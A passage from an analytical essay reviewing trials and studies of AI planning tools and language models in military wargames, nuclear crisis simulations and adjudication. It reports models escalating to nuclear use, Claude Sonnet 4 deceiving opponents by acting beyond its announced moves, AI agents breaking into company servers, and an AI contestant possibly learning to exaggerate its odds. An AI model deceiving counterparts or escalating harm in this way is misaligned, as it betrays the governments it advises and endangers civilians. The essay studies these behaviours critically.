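The Air Force held DASH-3 in September 2025, with participants from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results as described by Colonel John Ohlund, director of the team that ran the trial. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard.

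Ohlund also listed many reasons for caution, which Breaking Defense published in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Six companies entered tools, but the 97% is one tool's score, and the other companies' scores aren't public. Picking the best of six makes the software look better than it is. If all six tools had a true rate of 80% and each wrote 30 plans, luck alone would raise the best score to about 89% on average.

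Before the trial, the winning company had also converted the whole briefing into a form that its software could use. People and software received the same 20 or so pages, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The officers had to remember all of this, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered parts. Reliable recall is a real advantage of software, but some of the 97% is due to the people who prepared the data.

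The human participants were working outside their training. Most knew air operations, but the problems included investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also replaced the classified networks and data that the participants normally use with unclassified approximations, so that civilian companies could take part. The problems and data were new to the software too, though unfamiliarity probably hurt people more. (A real headquarters would normally have an electronic warfare specialist, which matters when choosing a fair human comparison.)

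The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress by giving them only an hour for the problems and constantly pressing them to decide. This is easier to defend than the choice of unfamiliar problems, because war is stressful and software has the advantage of being unaffected by stress. But the result can't show how the same people would plan if they had a morning to think.

Writing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners by itself.

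Another limitation is that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the staff running the exercise added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. General Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 was a weather mistake, so the 97% is weak evidence that the developers had fixed that kind of error.

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans, the number of raters or the raters' qualifications. It is also unclear whether the raters knew which plans came from software, and knowing could have influenced them in either direction. The scoring sheet would be the most useful missing document, because without it nobody outside the trial can tell whether "tactically valid" means only that the aircraft had enough fuel and the right weapons, or also that the plan would have achieved the commander's aim.

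The rounded scores imply a minimum number of plans, which allows a rough check on whether the gap could be luck. A score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans, 28 of them viable, and one that rounds to 48% requires at least 21, ten of them viable. Even with these minimums, if each plan counts as an independent test, two equally good planners would produce a gap this wide in the software's favour only about once in 10,000 trials. Choosing the best of six tools makes such a gap more likely, but it would still be very rare, so the difference is probably real. It is still uncertain how much of it came from better planning rather than from tidy data and people working on unfamiliar problems.

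A plan could presumably count as viable and still need a lot of work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the software's answers were "about 80% solutions", which she found useful as a starting point.

### A rate per option is not a rate per decision

It would be easy to read the 48% as meaning that the officers failed at more than half of their problems. But the figure counts options, and a staff normally offers several for each problem. If each option is viable with probability 0.48, independently of the others, the chance that a set of three contains at least one viable plan is

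$$1 - (1 - 0.48)^3 = 1 - 0.52^3 \approx 0.86$$

So a staff with a 48% rate per option would have at least one workable option for 86% of its problems. The same calculation for software with a 97% rate gives more than 99.99%. This reduces the software's lead from 49 percentage points to 14.

The formula assumes that the options fail independently. If a team misremembers how much fuel its tankers carry, all three of its options may fail together. If all three always pass or fail together, the chance of having a viable plan falls back to 48%. A staff can also do better than 86% if its options have different weaknesses, so that whatever ruins one leaves another intact. This is a practical reason for the doctrinal test that options be distinguishable, since three crossings at the same ford at different hours would all fail if the ford were mined.

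Software that writes hundreds of options has the same weakness. The 6,000 solutions in DASH-2 come to about 300 per problem. A commander would probably learn more from three different plans than from 300 versions of one, and Henley doesn't say how many of the solutions were small variations on one another.

A viable plan among the three only helps if someone can recognise it. A commander who picked one at random would again have a 48% chance of getting a viable plan, though the staff's wargame should remove some of the bad plans before the commander chooses. To compare the software with a staff's decisions, the Air Force would need to report how often the commander's final choice was viable and how long the whole process took up to that choice.

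### Six officers, three language models and ten battles

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026), a study from the University of the Aegean in Greece, is much more open about its methods. The researchers gave ten battle scenarios to six military officers and three language models. The officers were two newly graduated second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years' service, and two colonels with more than 32. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

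The researchers removed names, dates and places from the scenarios so that the models couldn't rely on remembering what had happened. Sherman tanks became "medium tanks", for example. When asked which battle each scenario resembled, none of the models identified any of the ten correctly. Officers and models then answered the same questions. They assessed both sides, proposed three opening strategies for each, presented a debate between advisers, adapted to a setback such as a supply failure, and explained why the battle ended as it did.

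For scoring, the researchers drew up about 30 facts for each battle, covering what happened and why. Annotators who didn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model marked which facts it stated. Precision is the number of facts stated, divided by that number plus the claims that contradicted the record. Recall is the share of the listed facts that the answer included. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

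$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On the first battle, Salerno in Italy in 1943, o3 stated 26 of the 30 facts and made three false claims. Its precision was 26/29 (0.90), its recall was 26/30 (0.87) and its F1 was 0.88. The averages over all ten battles were close, but the times differed more.

| Participant | Average F1 | Average minutes per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Captain 2 | 0.893 | 81 |
| Colonel 1 | 0.882 | 64 |
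| Colonel 2 | 0.876 | 58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 | 0.9 |
| o3 | 0.865 | 2.4 |
| Captain 1 | 0.860 | 105 |
| Second lieutenant 1 | 0.849 | 160 |
| Second lieutenant 2 | 0.847 | 154 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 | 2.8 |

The best officer's recall was about three percentage points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, or roughly one more fact per battle. Doumanas and colleagues ran no significance tests and present the differences as descriptive only, which is sensible with six officers. In a separate assessment of the reasoning, experts rated the officers higher on terrain and the practical use of resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better at tracing how one event leads to another, for instance how a tactical mistake leads to a political crisis.

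The main weakness is that the F1 score doesn't measure the quality of a plan. The study asked for plans but scored them largely on whether they matched what happened in the battle, so an officer who proposed something better than the historical commanders did could earn fewer points. The method also favours long answers, because it didn't penalise claims that neither matched the list nor contradicted the record. This can help language models, which can write a lot in a minute.

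The scenarios have problems too. They came from the website of a company that makes miniature models for hobby wargames. One is a 1977 battle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany, which never took place, so its details can only be a game designer's assumptions. Every officer and every model named the right winner in all ten scenarios, so this measure can't separate good analysts from bad ones.

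The paper is also inconsistent about its procedure. Each model ran every scenario five times, and the researchers scored only the fifth run. They say in one passage that they chose it because it consistently had the most complete reasoning, and in another that they fixed the choice before the experiment because earlier tests had suggested that later runs were more stable. If the first explanation is right, each model was judged on the best of its five attempts. The second is odd because each run started in a fresh session with no memory of the others. The paper also gives the number of facts as 300 in the description of the method but 315 in the count of how often the annotators agreed.

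The study supports only the fairly modest conclusion that models from early 2025 could analyse a written battle scenario about as thoroughly as experienced officers, in one to three minutes instead of an hour or more. That would be useful to a staff that has to digest a long intelligence report before it starts planning.

### COA-GPT in the field

The US Army has an experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, which uses a language model to draft courses of action from military doctrine and human feedback. Its developers first described it in 2024. According to Doumanas and colleagues, it outperformed programs trained by reinforcement learning in scenarios built in StarCraft II and came close to expert human performance, though its developers stressed that people had to watch for invented or inconsistent output. StarCraft II is a computer game, and the software's knowledge of doctrine may not matter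 much there.

In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the aim as cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds. Leaders can sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want, which may work better than typing for an instruction like "come round behind this hill". Researchers can replace parts of the system without rebuilding it, and they regularly run experiments with soldiers to find where people and the software misinterpret each other.

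The Army published that account five days before the exercise ended, and it includes no measurements comparing COA-GPT with a staff on speed, viability or quality. The researchers say they next want to study how such tools change a planning staff's work and which skills planners will need most.

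## Judging strategy by its political ends

The tests in joint doctrine measure a plan against the mission a commander has received. A strategist also has to ask whether the mission is worth carrying out. For example, a government might order the capture of a town to end shelling across the border, but the army could take the town on schedule without reducing the shelling.

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made the classic argument for judging war by its political results. He held that war continues policy by other means, so the value of the political aim should decide how much a state sacrifices for it. If the sacrifice exceeds that value, the state should give up the aim and make peace. He also thought the result of a war was often not final, because the losing state might treat its defeat as a passing misfortune and wait for a better chance. By 1960, the French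 army had broken up most of the rebel units inside Algeria and would have been well ahead on a count of engagements won, yet France gave the country its independence in 1962.

### Why a battle is easier to score

A referee can score a battle because it ends and both sides roughly agree on what counts, such as ground, losses and time. Wars are harder to score. Governments choose their own aims and may change them halfway through, so a war that began over a province can become a war to hold an alliance together. The enemy helps decide whether the war is over, and allies may take years to show how far they still trust the winner. The outcomes also have no common unit, so anyone who combines them into one number has to choose their own weights.

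This is a strong case against a neutral score for strategy, but a government can still say what it wants and judge some plans better than others on that basis. It would have to weigh at least whether the war achieved its aims, what it took in lives and money, whether it escalated, how it affected alliances, and what kind of peace followed.

Suppose Blue's government is choosing between two plans for the town across the river. Under the first, Blue storms it within two days. Under the second, Blue cuts the roads into the town and offers talks, which will probably end with neither side keeping troops there. Advisers score both plans from 0 to 10 on each outcome, and higher is better. (All the numbers are invented.)

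| Outcome | Storm the town | Cut the roads and talk |
|---|---|---|
| Aims achieved | 9 | 5 |
| Cost | 4 | 7 |
| Escalation | 3 | 8 |
| Alliances | 4 | 7 |
| The peace that follows | 4 | 6 |

If the government gives the aims 60% of the weight and each other outcome 10%, storming the town scores 6.9 and talking scores 5.8. If all five outcomes count equally, storming scores 4.8 and talking 6.6. With a weight of $a$ on the aims and the rest divided equally among the other four outcomes, the plans tie when

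$$9a + \frac{15(1-a)}{4} = 5a + \frac{28(1-a)}{4}$$

which gives $a = 13/29$, or about 45%. A cabinet that puts the weight at 50% therefore orders the assault, and one that puts it at 40% opens talks, though both have read the same staff work. As in a staff's comparison of options, no calculation can supply the weights. Choosing them is a political act, and a developer who writes them into a program has performed it on the government's behalf.

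Adding up the scores is a political choice too, because it lets a quick victory make up for a wider war. Some governments would rather reject any plan above a certain level of risk, particularly if the risk is of a rare disaster that barely affects the average score.

### Experts and language models in the Taiwan Strait

Without an agreed score, researchers have often compared a model's choices with those of experts. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, did this with a fictional crisis in which a large number of small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The final version of the study has 214 national security experts in 48 teams. (The conference version that Lamparth and colleagues published in 2024 had 107 experts in 21 teams, which is why both figures are in circulation.)

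The teams advised the US president in two moves. In the first, they recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Before the second, the president used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. The teams then had to plan what to do next. The president's stated priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

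OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each setup. A single model wrote the discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then stated the team's choices. Its instructions were to imitate a human team accurately, so the study tested imitation more directly than judgement.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. For these actions, Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, which is a loose standard with 48 human teams. By a rough calculation, if half of the expert teams chose an action, a model's rate would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

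All three models favoured "hold fire unless fired upon" more than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, though not to let it fire by itself. In the second move, all three were more likely to increase defence production, and GPT-4o tended towards special operations. After a de-escalatory first move, human teams turned aggressive in the second move 65% of the time, while teams played by GPT-4o did so 86% of the time.

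The president's list of priorities included avoiding escalation, yet it made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change any model's choices. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to.

These models are now outdated, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to write more realistic discussions. Tests from 2026 show that newer models can track an opponent's habits, bluff and plan around a deadline. The tests haven't shown that newer models are reliably more restrained.

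### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

The best-known of these tests is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), from King's College London. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

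Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action also had a small chance of escalating further by accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

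At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. All-out attacks were rarer. Gemini chose one deliberately, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing.

| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
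|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

The win–loss records leave out the games that models played against themselves. A single test can also be misleading. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models, but with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne points out that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

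The scoring helps explain why the models escalated. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths and ruined cities didn't count against either side. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points at turn 11, and GPT-5.2 then won outright by threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Two other games ended with nuclear strikes that counted as knockout victories. The models never saw the numerical value of each option, but they could see what earlier moves had gained.

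A threat against cities also earned much less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne included this rule to separate threats from use. It also gave players who wanted full value from such a threat a reason to use a nuclear weapon first.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that backing down would lead many of their allies to defect. No humans played the game, so nobody knows how many officers would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules and briefings.

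Clausewitz wrote of a culminating point, after which an attacker who keeps going starts to lose the advantage. Payne found that the models pressed on more often than they recognised when to stop. That would be a serious fault in an adviser, though a game that rewards each step up the escalation ladder gives players little reason to stop.

A score based on the five political outcomes would rank some of these games differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliance leadership, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and one side slowly lost a little ground. By Payne's territorial score, this was an inconclusive game with a slight loser, but it was the only one of the 21 games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, and most governments would consider that the best result of the tournament.

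Claude's success without a deadline would also look different if judged by political ends. At low levels of tension, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at the middle and upper levels it usually went further than it had said it would. This helped it win. A real government that behaved this way would then have to negotiate peace with an enemy it had just deceived, and its allies would have seen the deception.

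### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026) replied to Payne in War on the Rocks with *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They call his study thoughtful but object to treating games between models as wargames in the usual sense. A wargame exists to study how people decide under pressure, which is why organisers question the players afterwards about their reasons. Games between language models give data about the models but very little about how a crisis between human leaders would go.

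Panda and Reddie are right about forecasting human crises, and they accept that such games can teach us about the models. A defence ministry needs that data to judge whether a model would be a good adviser. It is harder to tell whether a model's behaviour in one game carries over to anything else.

Panda and Reddie suspect that the escalation comes from the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or living with defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private meetings that the training text doesn't cover. This explanation is plausible, but neither they nor Payne tested it.

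They also misstate Payne's hypothesis. He suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 its restraint, and that a deadline could overcome that restraint. They credit him with nearly the opposite idea, that such training makes models escalate.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation, based on their own game. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

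League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may drive escalation more than the model's character does. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their game also differs from Payne's in at least two ways, the free choice of moves and the lack of set goals, so it can't show which feature of his game mattered.

Payne's results suggest that both explanations are partly true. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario changed, which suggests that the game affected its behavior. But the model matters too, because the alliance scenario stayed calm when GPT-5.2 played itself and led to threats of a strategic nuclear strike when Claude played Gemini. A proper test would give several models the same moves and vary only the objective, with enough games for each combination of model and objective to rule out luck.

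The third version of League and Dawson's game is the most worrying for anyone planning to use a model as an adviser. A government might give its staff the aim of settling a dispute "on its terms" without specifying what losses it would accept. Human planners would probably assume that the government also wanted to avoid nuclear war, but a model may need to be told.

The way a question is framed can also affect whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the opponent and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch, several of the nine models refused to answer. All nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's play in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide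 to how it would respond to a president who asked for advice.

### Measuring legal limits

A government can also set limits that no gain may override, and the law of war already supplies some. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, turned these limits into four measures for language models that choose targets in a simulated conflict. Two are the rates at which a model picks civilian targets and dual-use targets, such as power stations that serve both civilians and the military. The other two are the average and maximum of a casualty value, which represents the civilian harm accepted in the model's choices.

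Drinkall ran 90 simulations in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made the models look safer.

These models are old now, and Drinkall compared them with one another instead of with officers, so the scores can't show whether a human staff would have done better. The measures are more useful than the scores. Drinkall says strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer, but a strike on a civilian target breaks the law whether or not it helps win the war. The casualty values don't provide a similarly clear standard.

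*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also measures one kind of risk without combining it with a score for winning. Its 151 basic scenarios include 76 on escalation, for which the main figure is the share of answers in which the model chooses either a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Counting threats and use together is a political judgement, because states with nuclear weapons rely on threats to deter attack, and some would want an adviser who was prepared to recommend one.

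### When a model departs from the experts

When a model in Lamparth and colleagues' comparison chooses differently from the experts, it may have made a mistake or found a better option, and readers can't tell which from the level of agreement. This problem will remain even as models improve.

Suppose somebody knows the right answer to each of 100 two-option decisions. Experts choose correctly in 70, and two models each agree with the experts in 80.

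| | Agrees when experts are right (70 cases) | Agrees when experts are wrong (30 cases) | Total agreement | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Model B | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 |

A model that agrees with experts on 80% of decisions could be much better than they are, if it departs from them only where they are wrong, or much worse, if it departs from them only where they are right. In Go, the rest of the game settled whether AlphaGo's strange move was a good one, but a political crisis happens only once, so it is harder to tell whether a model was right to disagree with the experts.

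The Taiwan Strait game makes the problem worse, because its designers made sure that no action was the best one. The choices in the first move also had no effect on the second, so the game couldn't show their consequences. When the models held fire more readily than the experts, they may have been exposing a carrier to attack or preventing a war. Judging the models only by their agreement with the experts would also make GPT-3.5 the best of the three, although it was the weakest and the most inclined to fire at Chinese vessels.

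Agreement with humans is still the right standard for some purposes. A model that stands in for human players in a wargame should behave as they do, even when they make mistakes. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) takes this approach by giving models the same briefings and options as the human participants in crisis exercises. A staff can also use disagreement to decide which of a model's recommendations to examine first, especially where nearly all experts would choose the same option.

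But even near-unanimous experts could be wrong. Payne notes that no great-power crisis has ended in nuclear use since 1945, and that this may be weak evidence of how leaders would behave in a worse crisis. League and Dawson also think that games push people towards action, which could affect the choices experts make in a wargame.

One partial remedy is to compare predictions as well as choices. In Payne's game, each model had to forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own, so its forecast could be checked against what the opponent did. Experts could do the same. If a model held fire because it expected the Chinese vessels to withdraw, while the experts expected them to attack, playing out the vessels' next move would show whose forecast was better. If the model and the experts made the same forecast and still chose differently, they would probably be disagreeing about how much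 risk to accept, which is for the government to decide.

However, a good average forecast isn't enough. Claude's predictions were the most accurate of the three models', missing by an average of 85 points on a ladder that ran up to 1,000. Claude still failed to predict GPT-5.2's last-minute escalation in the game Claude had almost won.

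## Who decides what happened in the game

In Payne's crisis game, a formula converted each pair of moves into territory. Wargames about campaigns and politics seldom have such a formula, so when an AI system and a human staff compete in one, the adjudicator's opinions can determine the winner.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player in many games that explore unfamiliar problems. Organisers usually present the adjudicator as a neutral controller. Downes-Martin has worked on wargames for more than thirty years, including at the US Naval War College. His argument does not cover games that teach officers about familiar problems.

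He accepts that the problem is small in ordinary combat. If a battalion attacks a company across a river, physics and long records of small-unit fighting give a range of plausible results, and the adjudicator can roll dice to pick one. Nobody has such records for an information campaign during a regional nuclear conflict, because there have been few or no such conflicts. The adjudicator then has to decide, without data, what could happen, which of those things did happen, and how much each team finds out.

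An adjudicator can influence players' decisions by controlling what they learn. Suppose Blue bombs a Red headquarters. If the adjudicator tells Blue that the headquarters is out of action, Blue will probably attack the next morning. If the adjudicator reports only smoke, Blue may wait for a clearer picture.

Adjudicators may also steer a game on purpose. In what Downes-Martin calls an inductive game, they choose the outcome that will make the players face the problems the sponsor wants to study. To do that, they have to guess how the players will react, which is what the game was meant to find out.

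Expert advisers don't solve this, because they have no experience of the unfamiliar problem either. Downes-Martin asks why advisers who do know more than the players aren't playing themselves. One good reason he gives is that the organisers may want cyber attacks or supply to behave realistically without making the players spend time on them. He also names three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the people involved think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their results exactly. He thinks wargames with senior participants are likely to meet all three, though any resulting distortion may be unintentional.

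He proposes studying the adjudicators as players. The organisers would record what the adjudicators believed about each side and what they meant each ruling to convey, then compare that with how the teams understood the ruling. A 2009 deterrence game at the Naval War College collected this information from the players but not from the adjudicators, so it did not try the most distinctive part of his proposal.

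If Downes-Martin is right, whether an AI system beats a staff depends partly on the referee. Suppose the system advises Blue to bluff. A referee who thinks Red's generals are cautious will rule that they withdraw, and one who thinks they are reckless will rule that they attack. A system whose advice happened to fit the referee's view of Red would win more often, even if it was no better at predicting what the real Red would do.

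Who judges the outcome hardly matters for Ataraxos, because the rules of Stratego settle every fight between two pieces. It matters somewhat in a game about a river crossing and a great deal in one about a crisis between governments. So the claims that would matter most to a defence ministry, those about strategy in situations that have never occurred, also depend most on who is judging.

### The rehearsals for Midway

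In May 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the officer playing the Americans sent bombers from the atoll against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled two dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, thought this was ludicrous. He reportedly cut the number of hits to three, which kept the Akagi afloat, and the Kaga later returned to the games. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

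Ugaki's ruling may have been more realistic than the dice, which complicates the usual moral that the Japanese ignored a correct warning. The hobby blog Naval Wargames (2011) points out that the bombers in the rehearsal were B-17s, which never hit an enemy ship in the real battle, so three hits was a better estimate than nine. (The carriers were lost to dive bombers.) But Ugaki was the wrong person to make the ruling, because he was helping to direct the operation that the game was supposed to test. He probably would not have stepped in if the dice had favored Japan too much.

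Accounts also differ on what the rehearsals got right. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, the officer playing the Americans did what their admiral later did, with remarkably similar results, and the umpire ruled his actions "impossible". Downes-Martin discusses the same contingency, an American carrier force appearing on the Japanese flank, and thinks the game couldn't have predicted it. In his view, the failure was that nobody challenged the beliefs that led officers to dismiss the possibility, because those officers were too senior.

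No records of the games survive, and the story of the dice comes from a single eyewitness account, a 1955 book by the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Historians have since attacked Fuchida's reliability. He claimed that the Japanese carriers were five minutes from launching a decisive strike when the Americans hit them, but Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used the carriers' flight records to argue that the strike aircraft were still below deck, as Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of ’em!* (2014) recounts. Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, endorsed a rebuttal of Parshall's criticisms of Fuchida, although that dispute was about Pearl Harbor.

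Neither dispute is about the dice rolls. Parshall and Tully call the rehearsals themselves "a mockery of professional staff work". Senior officers probably did skew the games in their own favour, but the exact numbers of hits are less certain than their constant retelling suggests.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the Americans also restored a fleet that had been sunk in a war game. US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that tested new ways of fighting, ran Millennium Challenge over three weeks in July and August 2002. The game cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with exercises by real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, a fictional power in the Persian Gulf.

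Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that Blue couldn't intercept them. When Blue's fleet came close, he attacked first, with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation calculated that Blue had lost 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers then returned the ships to the game and carried on.

General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that leaving Blue's fleet sunk would have wasted the remaining days of the experiment. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise landings that only made sense if Blue still had ships. An exercise meant to try out new methods can reasonably reset after a disaster, much as a flight instructor resets the simulator after a crash.

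The later restrictions are harder to defend. Van Riper said the controllers told him to switch on air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them, and barred him from attacking the aircraft carrying Blue's airborne troops. He gave up command partway through the exercise. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, one of the senior officers in charge, denied that anyone had fixed the result. But the command acknowledged in its final report that the limits on the opposing force had grown until the ending was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory.

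People still disagree about whether the organisers spoiled a fair test or ran a training event that outsiders mistook for one. Van Riper's success also doesn't prove that the attack would have worked in the Gulf. A computer model calculated how many missiles got through the fleet's defences, and a different model might have given a lower number.

The official record would have listed a defeat for an AI system commanding Red and a victory for one commanding Blue, though neither result would have reflected the system's decisions. The organisers of an AI trial can avoid this by ending the scored game when the fleet sinks and treating everything after the reset as a new game. At the least, they should publish each override, the reason for it and the side it helped.

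### Running the same judge twice

Using software as the judge seems to avoid these problems, since a program has no career at stake. The best available test of how consistently AI judges rule is *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Epstein reused the logs of an exercise about a recent incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. The players, who included the AI laboratory, investigators and a regulator, all followed fixed scripts. They took 42 actions in each of nine games, 378 in total. For each action, the player stated the chance of success and gave arguments for and against. The adjudicator set a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determined whether the action succeeded.

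The adjudication methods differed only in how they set the die-roll target. The rigid method used a rulebook to convert the player's stated odds into a target and adjust it for the number of arguments. Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge could change the rulebook's number, and under the free method, it set its own. Epstein kept the original die rolls throughout, so any change in an action's outcome came from the ruling.

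In one case, a player claimed an action had a 60% chance of success, and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using its own judgment, set a target of 12 and added no bonus, so the same action failed.

Epstein then had two judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, rule on everything again. He also compared the two judges with each other.

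| Comparison | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Under free adjudication, asking the same AI judge again changed nearly as many outcomes as asking a different company's model. Switching models changed the outcome about three percentage points more often, but nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. Organisers would probably gain more from limiting how freely the judge can rule than from spending weeks choosing the best one.

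Epstein also tried a panel of four AI judges from different developers and took their median judgment. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the panel and the rulebook nearly agreed. In a contest between an AI system and a staff, those changes could decide the match if the 24 mostly helped one side and the 16 mostly hurt the other.

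A conclusion tends to be less stable when it rests on fewer rulings. One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents would take up the work of the old one, rested on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook but in all nine under the panel. All four judge-and-method combinations that Epstein re-ran gave a different count of games the second time. Another finding, which rested on 190 rulings, held in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run and fell to eight in only one of the re-runs.

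A rough calculation shows what this could do to a close match. Suppose that ten rulings decide it, that a second run of the judge has a 15% chance of reversing each one, and that the reversals are independent. The chance that at least one changes is

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

With a 3% chance of reversal, it falls to about 26%. One reversal might not change the winner, but an organiser can't know whether it did without running the judge twice.

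The panel members' own confidence could not be used to find the weak rulings, because none of them said they were unsure in any of the 1,511 rulings, though they had that option. Epstein had expected members to disagree most about the actions whose outcomes the panel changed, but found almost no relationship between the two (a correlation of 0.02).

These results measure stability rather than correctness, since a referee who always ruled for Blue would be perfectly stable. The exercise had no right answers to check against, and no human umpires ruled on the same actions, so officers might be steadier than the AI judges or much less steady. Epstein's organisation also built the exercise and the software that he tested. The companies might have altered their models in the six weeks between the first runs and the re-runs. His rigid method starts from the player's own odds, so it rewards a player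 who exaggerates them, which an AI contestant might quickly learn to do.

### AI referees in military games

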